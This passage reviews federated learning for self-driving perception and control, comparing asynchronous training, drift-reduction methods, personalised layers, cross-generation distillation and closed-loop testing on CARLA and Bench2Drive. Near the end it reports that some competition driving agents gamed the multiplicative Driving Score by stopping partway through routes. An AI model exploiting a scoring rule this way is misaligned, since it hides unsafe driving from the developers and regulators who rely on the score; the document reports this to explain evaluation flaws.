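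The FedBuff proof also assumes that every client is equally likely to supply the next update, which is false for a fleet that includes both the city car and the valley car. Even where the assumptions hold, the proof covers only the error averaged over clients, so training can converge to a model that still performs badly in the valley.

### Two automotive results that disagree

The steering study and the work of Cherukuri and colleagues appear to reach opposite conclusions about asynchronous training. The detection scores are for YOLOv8.

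| Test | Central | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering-angle error (lower is better) | 13.2 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| mAP on KITTI (higher is better) | 81.6 | 87.5 | 82.0 |
| mAP on BDD100K | 61.4 | 61.5 | 45.7 |
| mAP on nuScenes | 56.3 | 60.6 | 41.8 |

Steering was the easier test for an asynchronous method. A small network predicted one number per image, with the driver's own steering as the correct answer. The images all came from one 6-kilometre route near Los Angeles, split into four parts, one for each simulated car. The network trained on the first 70% of each part and was tested on the rest, so a method that focuses on the most recent images may have had an advantage.

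Asynchronous training also beat synchronous training mostly because of one car, on a hilly stretch where the error fell from 23.0 to 18.6. The error rose slightly on the two stretches of highway and city. With four cars and a limit of six versions, no update could be very stale. The study shows that mild asynchrony did no overall harm on one road in 2021, but not that a fleet can ignore delays.

Detection is harder. BDD100K has ten object classes, some of them rare, and the client with the least data has only 22 labelled motorcycles. Cherukuri and colleagues attribute the low asynchronous scores to updates from fast clients dominating the model. This is plausible, but their experiment can't separate that effect from at least two others.

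One possible reason the asynchronous BDD100K model did worse is that it had less training. The asynchronous runs were limited to ten updates. If that means ten updates from single clients, the asynchronous model learned from 10 client updates and the synchronous one from 80, because all eight clients took part in all ten rounds. A model with an eighth of the training would do worse even if every update were fresh.

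The other is that the data were divided very unevenly. The clients shared one processor, so those with the fewest images would have finished first. If they supplied most of the ten updates, the model would have learned little from the two clients that hold three-quarters of the labelled cars. Synchronous training without those two clients scored 47.8, close to the asynchronous 45.7. This similarity is only suggestive, because Cherukuri and colleagues don't report whose updates the server merged, but it shows that missing data could produce a gap of this size without any staleness.

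They also did not model network delays, so it is unclear how stale the updates were. The drop of almost 16 points on BDD100K therefore does not measure the effect of staleness. Merging updates one at a time may well have caused some of the drop, given that Lu and colleagues found FedAsync 7 to 12 points behind when every method had equal time. A fairer driving test would give both methods the same number of client updates, record each delay and repeat the runs. *Aggregation Delayed Federated Learning* also keeps the average number of clients working in parallel the same for both methods.

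### Methods that account for movement

Some newer methods adapt to how cars move. *Mobility-Aware Asynchronous Federated Learning with Dynamic Sparsification* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one called MADS, in which clients exchange models with the server only when they come within range. The server itself can travel in a vehicle. Each car estimates how much it can send before it loses contact, sends its largest changes first, and keeps the rest to add to its next upload. The car also uses more transmission power when its copy of the shared model is old.

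Yan and colleagues found that faster cars connect to the server more often, so their models are less stale, but each connection is shorter. Learning was therefore quickest at moderate speeds. At an average of 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), MADS reached 71.2% accuracy on small photographs, compared with 57.5% for an asynchronous method that sends only complete updates. An asynchronous method that also sends partial updates but doesn't adapt them to staleness and energy reached 68.3%, so most of the gain came from sending partial updates.

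Yan and colleagues also tested MADS on Argoverse, a collection of real vehicle movements from Pittsburgh and Miami. The task was to predict where vehicles would be over the next three seconds, and MADS reduced the average position error by 9.46% compared with the existing methods. The driving data is relevant, but they divided it evenly among 20 simulated devices whose movements were unrelated to the recordings, so no device both was hard to reach and held unusual traffic data.

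The proof assumes that the gaps between meetings follow an exponential distribution rather than having a fixed maximum, so very long gaps are possible but extremely rare. The longest average gap simulated was 1,600 seconds. At that average, the probability of a gap of eight hours or more is about one in 66 million, yet any car parked overnight away from the server will have a gap that long, so the analysis suits taxis circling a city centre better than privately owned cars.

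Fittipaldi and colleagues studied the opposite problem, cars that stay near the server too long. The district with longer trips had more cars taking part in each round, but its model learned more slowly. They suspected that the model was overfitting to the cars that kept returning the same data. Capping the number of rounds per car cut participation by 47%, sped up early learning and left the final accuracy about the same.

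That experiment used handwritten digits. In further tests with a stronger network, on small photographs and German traffic signs, long stays caused only a minor bias. Every car had the same mixture of classes, so the tests didn't cover cases where the cars that stay longest also see different roads. Still, a cap is easy to add and would stop a car stuck in traffic beside a roadside server from dominating the model.

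*QoS-Aware Federated Learning for Multimodal In-Cabin Interaction in Smart Vehicles* (Gül, Nakıp and colleagues, 2026) describes FedQoS, a system that lets the car decide when to take part. The car trains only when it has enough new data and battery charge. It then scores the update by how much the model has changed, minus penalties for a slow connection and low energy, and sends it only if the score is high enough. The server gives late updates less weight, using the same square-root rule as in the example.

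FedQoS blocked 85.3% of transmissions and sent 76.7% less data than federated averaging, with about a 5% loss in accuracy. The data were real recordings of drivers, including cabin video and heart signals, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work for detecting pedestrians. The test had only ten simulated clients and no realistic model of how cars move.

The scoring rule could help or harm the snowy car. It measures movement by squared distance, so car C's change of −0.60 counts 36 times as much as car B's +0.10. This would help an unusual car overcome a poor connection, but it would also help a car with a faulty camera. If the connection is bad enough, the penalty outweighs the rest of the score and the car doesn't send its update. Gül and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the clients, which could hide a large loss of accuracy for the cars that the rule blocked most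 often.

### Measuring staleness by what the model does

Counting versions is a crude measure of staleness because the shared model may change a great deal in five versions early in training and hardly at all near the end. Lu and colleagues' FedPSA therefore measures staleness by comparing how the client's model and the shared model behave.

In FedPSA, each client estimates how much its model's error would change if each weight were set to zero individually. It uses a small batch of inputs that all clients share, which can be random noise, and compresses the estimates into 16 numbers. The server does the same for the shared model and compares the two sets of numbers by cosine similarity. Like FedBuff, FedPSA collects updates in a buffer, but it counts an update more heavily when the client's numbers are closer to the shared model's. This preference gets stronger as training settles and the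 updates get smaller.

When the data was divided most unevenly, FedPSA scored 61.8% on the easier photo dataset, compared with 58.1% for FedBuff and 47.3% for FedAsync. On the harder dataset, FedPSA scored 26.7%, FedBuff 20.3% and FedAsync 12.2%. When Lu and colleagues made response times five times as long, FedPSA's score fell by 1.2 points and FedBuff's by 2.4. They describe FedPSA as best in every setting, but their tables show FedBuff slightly ahead in 3 of the 12 settings. None of the tests used driving data.

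The measure is also unreliable for individual updates. Lu and colleagues checked whether a high similarity score meant that the client's gradient pointed in the same direction as the server's. The correlation was only 0.19 for single updates, but 0.76 when they averaged updates with similar scores. A server that merges five or ten updates at a time will often misjudge some of them.

A more basic difficulty for driving is that FedPSA gives less weight to a model that behaves differently from the shared one, whether it is old or has learned from different roads. Lu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps clients with unusual data from biasing the shared model. But it means car C could train on its snowy roads, report on time and still lose influence.

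## Finding the roads and cars that the shared model serves badly

An update can raise a model's overall score while making the model much worse on some roads. Suppose 95% of test cases come from ordinary driving and 5% from snow, and an update changes the share of objects that the model detects:

| Condition | Share of cases | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 95% | 90% | 91% |
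| Snow | 5% | 60% | 45% |
| Overall | 100% | 88.5% | 88.7% |

A developer who checks only the overall score would release this update. In 10,000 cases, the new model misses 95 fewer objects in ordinary driving and 75 more in snow. With these shares of ordinary and snowy driving, each point gained in ordinary driving offsets a loss of up to 19 points in snow. If the two conditions counted equally, the score would fall from 75% to 68%, but a developer can calculate this only with a record of which test images show snow.

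### How local training pulls models apart

Client drift can cause such losses. All clients start a round with the same model, but each local training step fits a client's copy more closely to its own data. The longer the clients train before the server averages their models, the more the copies differ, and the average may then fit their combined data poorly.

An example with one weight, w, and two cars with equal amounts of data shows the effect. The ordinary car's error is (w − 1.2)², which is lowest at w = 1.2. The snowy car's error is 3(w − 0.4)², which is lowest at w = 0.4 and rises three times as steeply. The sum of the two errors is lowest at w = 0.6. If each car took one small training step per round, the average of their weights would approach 0.6. If each car instead trains until its own error is lowest, the cars return 1.2 and 0.4, which average 0.8. The snowy car's error is then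 0.48, four times what it would be at 0.6. More rounds don't help, because the cars return the same two values every time.

Averaging more often would reduce the drift, but it would also require many more rounds of communication, making federated averaging less practical for cars with poor connections.

Differences in computing power and participation can make the drift worse. If the snowy car has a slow processor and gets only halfway from 0.8 to its best value, it returns 0.6 and the average rises to 0.9. If it misses the round, the shared value becomes 1.2 and the car's error rises to 1.92. Clipping, median-based defences and giving late updates less weight can further reduce the car's influence.

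Sensor differences can also make local models diverge. *On the Federated Learning Framework for Cooperative Perception* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses data from cars, buses and trucks whose cameras sit at different positions and angles. A bus and a car on the same street therefore record the same pedestrian from different viewpoints, and their local training can push the shared model in different directions.

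### What missing clients and small images cost

Cherukuri and colleagues also left out other pairs of clients in their dropout tests on BDD100K, which mainly measure the cost of losing data.

| Clients left out | Share of labelled cars lost | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.5 |
| Largest | 50% | 58.6 |
| Two largest | 75% | 47.8 |
| Third and fourth largest | 19% | 52.8 |
| Fifth and sixth largest | 5% | 56.8 |
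| Two smallest | 2% | 59.1 |

The fall to 47.8 is unsurprising when three-quarters of the labelled cars are missing. All eight clients have a similar mixture of objects, so the test doesn't show what happens when the only client with a particular kind of road drops out. The other rows are harder to explain, because the score fell by 2.9 points when half of the labelled cars were missing but by 8.7 points when a fifth were. Chance may be part of the reason, since each result comes from a single run.

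When clients left and rejoined from round to round on KITTI, final scores ranged from 86.8 to 87.5, compared with 87.5 when all clients took part. Occasional absences may do little harm if the same client returns in other rounds.

Cherukuri and colleagues also varied the size of some clients' training images, keeping the others at 640 × 640 pixels. On BDD100K, the score fell from 61.5 to 57.4 when the two largest clients used 320 × 320 pixels, and rose to 66.3 when they used 960 × 960. It was 61.1 when the two smallest clients used 320 × 320. On KITTI, reducing the largest client's images to 320 × 320 lowered the score from 87.5 to 81.2.

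These scores describe the shared model, not its performance in the car with the weaker hardware. When every client trained on 320 × 320 images, YOLOv8 reached 41.2 on BDD100K. A car that can process only small images may therefore detect far fewer objects than expected from the shared model's score of 61.1.

Some sensor problems can be reduced without more training. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) ran publicly released detectors on three vehicles with different camera set-ups. A series of corrections improved vehicle detection on most of the set-ups without changing the detectors' weights. Such corrections are worth trying before concluding that a car needs its own model.

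### Night and snow

Cherukuri and colleagues trained separate groups of clients on daytime and night-time images, then tested both models on both kinds of image. These are the mAP scores:

| Detector | Test images | Trained by day | Trained at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | Day | 62.5 | 48.6 |
| YOLOv8 | Night | 51.3 | 54.2 |
| Deformable DETR | Day | 63.85 | 41.94 |
| Deformable DETR | Night | 42.35 | 49.77 |

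The day-trained YOLOv8 scores 11.2 points lower at night than by day, mostly because night images are harder. The night-trained model scores 54.2 on them, just 2.9 points more than the day-trained model. For Deformable DETR, that difference is 7.4 points. The differences are larger on daytime images, where the night-trained models score below the day-trained ones by 13.9 points for YOLOv8 and 21.9 for Deformable DETR. BDD100K has about 34,000 daytime and 31,000 night-time images, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain this.

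The weather tests compare a YOLOv8 model trained on one kind of weather with a model trained on all five.

| Weather | Images | Trained on this weather | Trained on all weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 42,690 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Overcast | 10,009 | 65.5 | 62.1 |
| Snow | 6,316 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Rain | 5,808 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| Cloudy | 5,619 | 63.9 | 63.7 |

Mixed training lowers performance most on snow, by 5.7 points. Rarity alone can't be the reason, because rainy and cloudy images are even rarer and performance on them barely falls. Client drift is also a doubtful explanation, because Cherukuri and colleagues divided each weather's images among the clients at random, so every client in the mixed test probably had some snow. They didn't train a central model on all five kinds of weather, which would have shown whether mixed data cause the same loss without federation. Although the cause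 is unclear, the result gives developers a good reason to report performance on snow separately.

### Reducing drift in a single shared model

FedProx, a variant of federated averaging, penalises a client for moving far from the shared model. Each client minimises

F(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − w_shared‖²

where F is its ordinary training error, w_shared is the model it received and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-car example with μ = 2 and a shared value of 0.8, the ordinary car returns 1.0 instead of 1.2, and the snowy car returns 0.5 instead of 0.4. Their average is 0.75, and over further rounds it settles at 0.72. A stronger penalty would bring the final value closer to 0.6, but each round would make less progress.

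In nine comparisons by Cherukuri and colleagues, FedProx scored between 0 and 0.5 points higher than federated averaging and increased the largest client's training time by 15 to 18%. Their clients had similar mixtures of objects, so there may have been little drift to correct. The test is weak evidence of how FedProx would perform in a fleet where some cars drive in snow and others never do.

Another method, SCAFFOLD, corrects the direction of each training step. Each client keeps a record of its own typical gradient, and the server keeps an average over all clients. During training, the client adds the server's average minus its own record to its gradient. At a shared value of 0.8, the gradients in the example are −0.8 for the ordinary car and +2.4 for the snowy car, with an average of +0.8. The ordinary car adds 1.6 to its gradient and the snowy car subtracts 1.6, so both start with a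 gradient of +0.8 and move towards 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues modified this method to give a client's record more weight when the client's predictions differ more from the shared model's. FedPSA does the opposite, favoring clients that behave like the shared model. Their change could help the snowy car, but also a car with a misaligned camera. They report better accuracy for most clients, so accuracy may not have improved for the rest.

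Yuca and colleagues tested a third approach, FedLEx, on traffic signs. Each client first trains alone for a while and records the squared change in every weight. The server averages these records and rescales them to between 0 and 1. In later rounds, clients multiply their changes by these numbers, so weights that hardly changed on any client's data stay almost fixed. Because the changes are squared, unusual clients count for more. In the earlier three-car example, the changes were +0.20, +0.10 and −0.60, so car C would supply 88% of the squared total. This keeps the weight free to change, but not necessarily in car C's direction.

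With 20 clients and very uneven data, FedLEx was 18.66 percentage points more accurate than federated averaging on German traffic signs and 28.75 points more accurate on Belgian ones. The advantage shrank as the data became more even. These figures are averages over five runs, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. However, some of the gain may come from smaller steps, because FedLEx's multipliers never exceed 1 and so shorten every update, while both methods used the same learning rate. A comparison with federated averaging at a lower learning rate would show how much. The model also only had to name signs in small, ready-cropped images, which is easier than driving.

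FedLEx's extra records are the ones that allowed a server to infer which signs a client had seen. The attack worked best on clients with few kinds of sign, so FedLEx exposes the most about the unusual clients it is meant to help. The three-server remedy took about 20 seconds to combine two clients' values when the servers followed the rules. The strongest protection against dishonest servers took about 1 hour 45 minutes, for a model with one-fortieth as many weights as YOLOv8x.

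### Keeping part of the model in the car

Personalisation lets clients use models that differ from one another. A simple version, FedBN, keeps the normalisation layers local and averages everything else. These layers rescale the network's internal values, which may differ between dark and bright images. Keeping them local lets each client adjust for its own conditions.

*FedCKA* (Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar, 2026) compared several such methods on nuScenes. Each of the five clients held all the recordings from one combination of place, light and weather, and the task was to locate objects in 3D using cameras and lidar. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed.

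| Client | Training scenes | Trained alone | Federated averaging | FedBN | FedCKA | Central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, clear day | 265 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Boston, rainy day | 125 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Singapore, day | 226 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Singapore, clear night | 71 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Singapore, rainy night | 13 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
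| Average | | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Federated averaging helped the two night clients, which had little data, and badly hurt the other three. A company in the Boston clear-day client's position would do better to train alone.

FedCKA chooses which layers to keep local. After local training, a client runs ten of its images through both its new model and the previous shared model and compares the two layer by layer. The similarity score is high when both versions of a layer represent the same images as similar to each other. Layers scoring below 0.25 stay local for that round, and the server averages the rest. On average, only 3.5% of the weights stayed local, and the comparison added 2.7% to the training time. FedCKA was the only federated method that improved on training alone for all five clients. Its advantage doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.25, since other thresholds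 gave average scores of about 0.60, compared with 0.56 for the best competing method.

The local layers often included normalisation layers, but also deeper layers that combine camera and lidar data, which may explain why FedBN helped so little. The final layers, which identify and locate objects, remained mostly shared. Sharing them helps clients that have no examples of some kinds of object.

Verhoog and colleagues blame the poor results of federated averaging on using a single model for different conditions. Their centrally trained model is evidence against this, because it is also a single model and scored highest for every client. The problem seems to be how federated averaging combines the clients' training. FedDyn, which limits drift but still produces one shared model, had an average score of 0.47, closing about a third of the gap between federated averaging and central training.

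The averages in the table have the same flaw as the overall score in the snow example. Verhoog and colleagues weight each client by its number of test scenes, so the Boston clear-day and Singapore daytime clients account for 74% of the average and the rainy-night client for 2%. The rainy-night client has only three test scenes, so its improvement from 0.33 to 0.50 is uncertain. The study also used only one dataset, which was already labelled.

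*FedE2E* (2026) adjusts normalisation for the opposite purpose, to make the clients' models easier to combine. Its server recalculates the models' normalisation statistics on its own driving data, which raised the driving score by 3.03 points.

### Grouping cars and choosing them more fairly

A compromise between one shared model and thousands of separate ones is to group similar clients and train one model per group. The server can group clients by how similar their updates are, or by known facts such as region and camera type.

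Grouping might work because a client with little data can do better with a neighbour's model than with its own. The solo models in the study by Verhoog and colleagues include two examples. On rainy days in Boston, the model trained on clear days there scored 0.60, while the model trained on those rainy days scored only 0.51. On clear nights in Singapore, the local daytime model scored 0.42 and the night model 0.24. The choice of neighbour matters, though, because the Boston clear-day model scored only 0.15 on rainy nights in Singapore.

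Grouping cars by the similarity of their updates conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Grouping them by region avoids this conflict but reveals to the server roughly where each car drives. A car that is alone in its group, such as the only one that drives in snow, gains nothing from federated learning.

Fairer selection keeps a single model but changes which cars train it. If 5% of a fleet drives in snow and the server picks 20 cars at random, about 36% of rounds will include none of them. Reserving four of the 20 places for these cars would guarantee that some take part. The server might also have to change the averaging weights, because federated averaging would still give these cars little influence if they had few images.

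Cherukuri and colleagues warn that clients with fast processors and large datasets could dominate the model if training relies on them. They also note that a large dataset isn't necessarily useful. They discuss selection rules that would balance these concerns but don't test any.

Reserving places for snowy cars uses up their differential privacy budgets faster, because in this example each one takes part four times as often as it would under random selection. Giving snow more influence may also lower the model's accuracy in ordinary driving, and the developer has to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

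### Passing knowledge between car generations

Federated averaging works only if all the models have the same structure. YOLOv8x has 68 million weights and YOLOv11x has 57 million, so a server can't average one with the other. When a carmaker introduces a new computer and a different detector, its older cars can no longer contribute to the new model through averaging, although they may have collected most of the fleet's data on driving in snow.

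RISE's *Knowledge Transfer and Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Object Detection Models*, a 2026 master's thesis proposal in the DREAM project, describes retraining for each new platform as costly and slow. The thesis would use the Zenseact Open Dataset to transfer knowledge between models with different structures. RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* introduces a published paper by RISE and Zenseact on training across cars without moving the images and on transferring knowledge between car generations.

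Distillation is one way to make the transfer, and Waymo uses it to produce models small enough for a car. The new model learns to reproduce the old models' outputs on a shared set of images, so the models can have different internal structures. *FedADAS* (2026) uses federated distillation to recognise drivers' yawns, and according to Vinnova, the DART2 project is exploring it for autonomous vehicles.

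The choice of images limits what the new model can learn. If the shared set contains no snow, the older cars can pass on little of what they learned from driving in it. In *FedE2E*, results changed depending on which simulated town supplied the server's images. A carmaker could include snowy recordings from its own test vehicles, but it would need to know in advance which conditions the new model might otherwise miss.

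When a carmaker adds a new type of sensor, the old model can't process its readings. The carmaker therefore needs recordings that both the old and new models can use, for example from a test vehicle that carries both sets of sensors.

### How many versions a developer can test

Every additional version of a model needs testing, including in conditions it was not trained for. Verhoog and colleagues tested each of their five personal models in all five conditions, producing 25 scores per method. A fleet of 100,000 cars with personal models would need 500,000 scores for the same five conditions, and the models would change again after further training.

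These cross-tests are necessary because a car drives in more than one condition. FedCKA's model for clear nights in Singapore scored 0.59 on its own test scenes but 0.53 on daytime scenes, where the daytime client's model scored 0.64. A car that drives both day and night would need either one model that handles both or two sets of local layers and a reliable way to switch between them. If the switching failed, the car could end up using its night layers in bright sunlight.

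Small test sets make bad versions hard to spot. With only 50 snowy cases, chance typically shifts the measured difference between two versions by about 10 points, so a real fall from 60% to 45% could easily look like bad luck. A developer could reuse one large, labelled test set for every version, but the cars would have to either send in their local layers or download the test and run it themselves. Neither option would show how a personal model performs on its owner's roads, where the images have no labels.

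A few versions, divided by region or camera type, are much easier to test than one per car. Even local normalisation layers need testing, because they change the model's output. The central model's strong results also suggest improving the shared model first, through better drift correction and participation, and adding a separate version only where tests show the shared one still falls short.

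## Testing a combined model before it drives

Most federated driving studies run a model on recorded images and compare its output with labels or with what a human driver did. Even Cherukuri and colleagues, who call their evaluation deployment-oriented, measure detection accuracy and the computation required without letting the model drive. A better detection score or a smaller steering error often goes with better driving, but the car can become more dangerous even when either measure improves.

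### Detection errors with different consequences

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example from a real street scene with nine labelled objects. The detector found five of them and made no false detections, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. The proposed safety score is 0, because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom a collision would probably have killed.

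Safety-oriented measures give each object a weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, base the weight on the object's distance, how close its path will come to the car and how soon. In one scene, a detector missed a car right beside the vehicle (weight 0.98 out of 1) and several distant cars on harmless paths (weight 0). When they ranked nine detectors this way, the one with the highest ordinary score (0.837) dropped behind the runner-up (0.835). The difference was small, and they picked settings that changed the ranking most. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, also include the likely injury, and count the most dangerous object 16 times as heavily as most others so that many easy detections can't outweigh one serious miss.

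The direction of an error also matters. If a detector places a truck two metres too far away, the car may brake too late, whereas placing it two metres too near only makes the ride less comfortable. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared detection scores with collision rates in a simulator. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP and 0.93 for a score that penalises boxes placed too far away or too small to cover the object. They then added a similar penalty when training an end-to-end model. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. These collisions are overlaps between planned paths and recorded traffic, so the improvement still needs to be confirmed in a test where the model drives.

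Federated learning research has barely begun to use such measures. In HABES's *A Federated Perception Architecture for Robust Safety-Relevant Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), ten simulated cars trained YOLOv8 detectors together, including one for roadside poles. The research group's announcement reports that federation made detection more consistent across the cars, but gives no scores. "Safety-relevant" in the title refers to the type of object, so it doesn't distinguish a pole in the car's path from one across the street.

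### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives images recorded while a human drove and outputs a steering angle or a path, but its output doesn't affect which image comes next. In a closed-loop test, the model steers the car.

Suppose a model always heads one degree too far left. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres a second and is almost a metre off its line after four seconds. Its cameras then show the road from a position that is rare in recordings of careful drivers, so the model's next decision may be worse. An open-loop test would record a one-degree error in every image but not the drift. It would give the same average error to a model whose errors alternate between left and right and that stays in its lane. The steering study that favoured asynchronous training used this kind of average.

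*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven driving models. Models with smaller path errors tended only weakly to have better closed-loop scores (a correlation of −0.36), and with so few models this could easily be chance. The model with the smallest path error had the second-worst closed-loop score.

A newer open-loop score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress, predicted closed-loop results much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. It was still misleading for one very cautious model, which had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues suggest that slight slowness adds up over a route, as a car misses a green light, falls behind and runs out of time. Replayed traffic also hides the effects of aggressive driving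 because it doesn't react to the car. This kind of open-loop score is an easy way to reject weak models, but it can't replace a closed-loop test for choosing between good ones.

### How a simulated drive becomes a score

For safety, researchers run most closed-loop tests in simulators. Many use CARLA, an open driving simulator, with a set of routes called Bench2Drive. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers 44 traffic situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. Of these, 39 come from CARLA's public competition and five are new. Each situation appears on five routes in different towns and weather, for a total of 220 routes of about 150 metres each.

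The success rate is the share of routes that the model completes in time without breaking a rule. The Driving Score also gives credit for partial success:

Driving Score = (1/N) · Σᵢ Rᵢ · Pᵢ

The driving score is the average of Rᵢ × Pᵢ over N routes, where Rᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completes and Pᵢ is its infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 if it breaks no rules, 63 if it runs one red light and 44.1 if it runs two.

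A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that drives perfectly but stops halfway. A developer therefore needs the number of collisions as well as the score. The score also depends on how the test treats slow driving. Wang and colleagues cite a model that scores 65.9 when the test penalises slowness and 73.9 when it reports speed separately.

### FedE2E: learning to drive from four towns

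*FedE2E* is the fullest closed-loop test of federated driving so far. Lian and López used data from four simulated towns, each representing an organisation that keeps its recordings private. Each town has between 72,459 and 125,655 samples. A sample pairs a front and a rear image, the car's speed and a navigation command with an expert driver's steering, throttle and braking. The model learns to produce steering and acceleration. Lian and López tested every method on all 220 Bench2Drive routes with three random seeds.

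| Method | Exchanges | Driving Score | Success rate | Route completed | Infraction penalty (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 1 | 7.05 | 0% | 8.5% | 0.93 |
| FedProx | 1 | 26.32 | 1.8% | 58.4% | 0.47 |
| FedDF | 1 | 51.78 | 20.6% | 69.7% | 0.73 |
| FedE2E | 1 | 55.85 | 24.7% | 71.5% | 0.78 |
| Federated averaging | 5 | 58.54 | 25.0% | 78.2% | 0.74 |
| FedE2E | 5 | 60.35 | 27.0% | 79.5% | 0.75 |
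| Central training | – | 63.30 | 29.2% | 80.1% | 0.78 |

Plain averaging failed after one exchange because each of the four models had trained alone for 80 passes over its data, an extreme case of client drift. FedDF and FedE2E use distillation instead of averaging the weights. The server trains a new model to match the client models' average predictions in FedDF and their internal features in FedE2E.

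Teachers that trained apart may represent the same scene by quite different numbers, much as two maps can show the same streets with north pointing in different directions. After adjusting the teachers' normalisation statistics to its own images, the server therefore finds a matrix R for each teacher k that brings its features as close as possible to the student's:

min ‖XₖR − Xₛ‖², with RᵀR = I

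Xₖ and Xₛ are the teacher's and student's features for the server's images. The condition on R allows only rotations and reflections, so the distances between scenes in the teacher's features stay the same. Removing this step lowered the Driving Score by 5.05 points.

The server then takes a weighted average of the aligned features. It divides half of the weight equally among the teachers and gives the other half mainly to those whose features agree with the others'. If two of three teachers agree, the one that differs gets about a fifth of the weight instead of a third. If only one of the three clients had driven in snow, it would lose influence this way, although its share couldn't fall below a sixth.

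The student learns from both the teachers' combined features and the expert's recorded controls. The features guide only the layers that interpret the scene. The later layers, which turn that interpretation into steering and acceleration, learn only from the recorded controls, so the server needs labelled driving data. In the main test, the server had all 94,111 samples from one town, a quarter of the total. A model trained on that town alone scored 46.89, so the other three towns' models added about nine points. A carmaker could collect such data with its own test cars, since recording a test driver's controls is much cheaper than drawing boxes around pedestrians.

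With more exchanges, plain averaging nearly caught up with FedE2E, which uses distillation only to produce the first shared model and then switches to ordinary federated averaging. FedE2E's lead of 1.81 points after five exchanges could be chance, because averaging's scores had a standard deviation of 1.40 over only three seeds. FedE2E is most useful to organisations that can share a trained model only once.

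### What the driving scores hide

After one exchange, federated averaging had the best infraction penalty in the table, 0.93, but it completed only 8.5% of the average route, or about 13 metres, so it had little opportunity to hit anything. A car that never moved would score 1, the best possible. If the model had committed infractions at the same rate over whole routes, its penalty would have fallen to roughly 0.42, compared with 0.71 for FedE2E.

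Some entrants in CARLA's public competition learned to exploit this effect by looking for the best moment to stop. When penalty factors are multiplied, a car that runs a red light after every tenth of a route scores 10.3 if it stops at 30% of the route but only 2.8 if it finishes. CARLA's organisers noticed the tactic and changed the formula in March 2025. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* divides by 1 plus a weighted count of infractions instead of multiplying factors, so a car that breaks rules at a steady rate always scores higher by driving further. Bench2Drive's published formula still multiplies the factors.

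The Driving Score can also rise while the model completes fewer routes cleanly. Between FedE2E's first and second exchanges, the score rose from 55.85 to 56.84, but the success rate fell from 24.7% to 21.2%, a loss of about eight routes. The car got further on average but broke more rules. After the fourth exchange, the Driving Score fell from 59.58 to 58.32. A developer therefore can't assume a later version is safer and has to test each one before release.

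Emergency braking is the most relevant of the five driving abilities that Bench2Drive scores separately. Each ability score is the average success rate over that ability's situations, according to *iPad* (2025), a paper on another driving model. Emergency braking has 12 situations, tested on 60 routes. After one exchange, federated averaging passed none of them, FedDF 23.9%, FedE2E 28.3% and central training 33.3%. FedE2E thus passed about 17 routes and the central model 20. *FedE2E* gives no braking results for later exchanges, so it is unclear whether the small gain in the overall score after five exchanges includes better braking.

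Even the centrally trained model failed on about 156 of the 220 routes. Much stronger models exist. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports one with a 72% success rate, though it learned from a better expert driver. The FedE2E model used only two images as input, shrunk to 400 × 225 pixels. It performed nearly as well as the centrally trained model, which is encouraging, but a more capable model might lose more performance under federation. Bench2Drive includes routes in towns that appear in the training data, and *FedE2E* doesn't report those routes separately, so its results give limited evidence about driving in unfamiliar places.

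A Bench2Drive score can overstate how well a model drives. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the benchmark's standard controller often replaces a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset, one well-known model scored 53.4 with this help and 19.8 without it, while another scored about 52 either way. The controller's help probably didn't affect FedE2E, whose model produces steering directly instead of a path for the controller to follow. But in the same study, a car that ignored its cameras, drove at a constant 18 kilometres an hour and steered towards the route scored 48.6, which suggests that a Driving Score in the fifties may reflect little understanding of traffic.

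### A test for each release

A release test should use the same scenarios, simulator settings and controller for every version. It should also include a blind baseline, because a test is too easy if a blind car can nearly pass it. Each test should be repeated with different seeds because the Driving Score varies between runs. Wang and colleagues put the typical variation at about five points, although most of FedE2E's results varied by less than one point.

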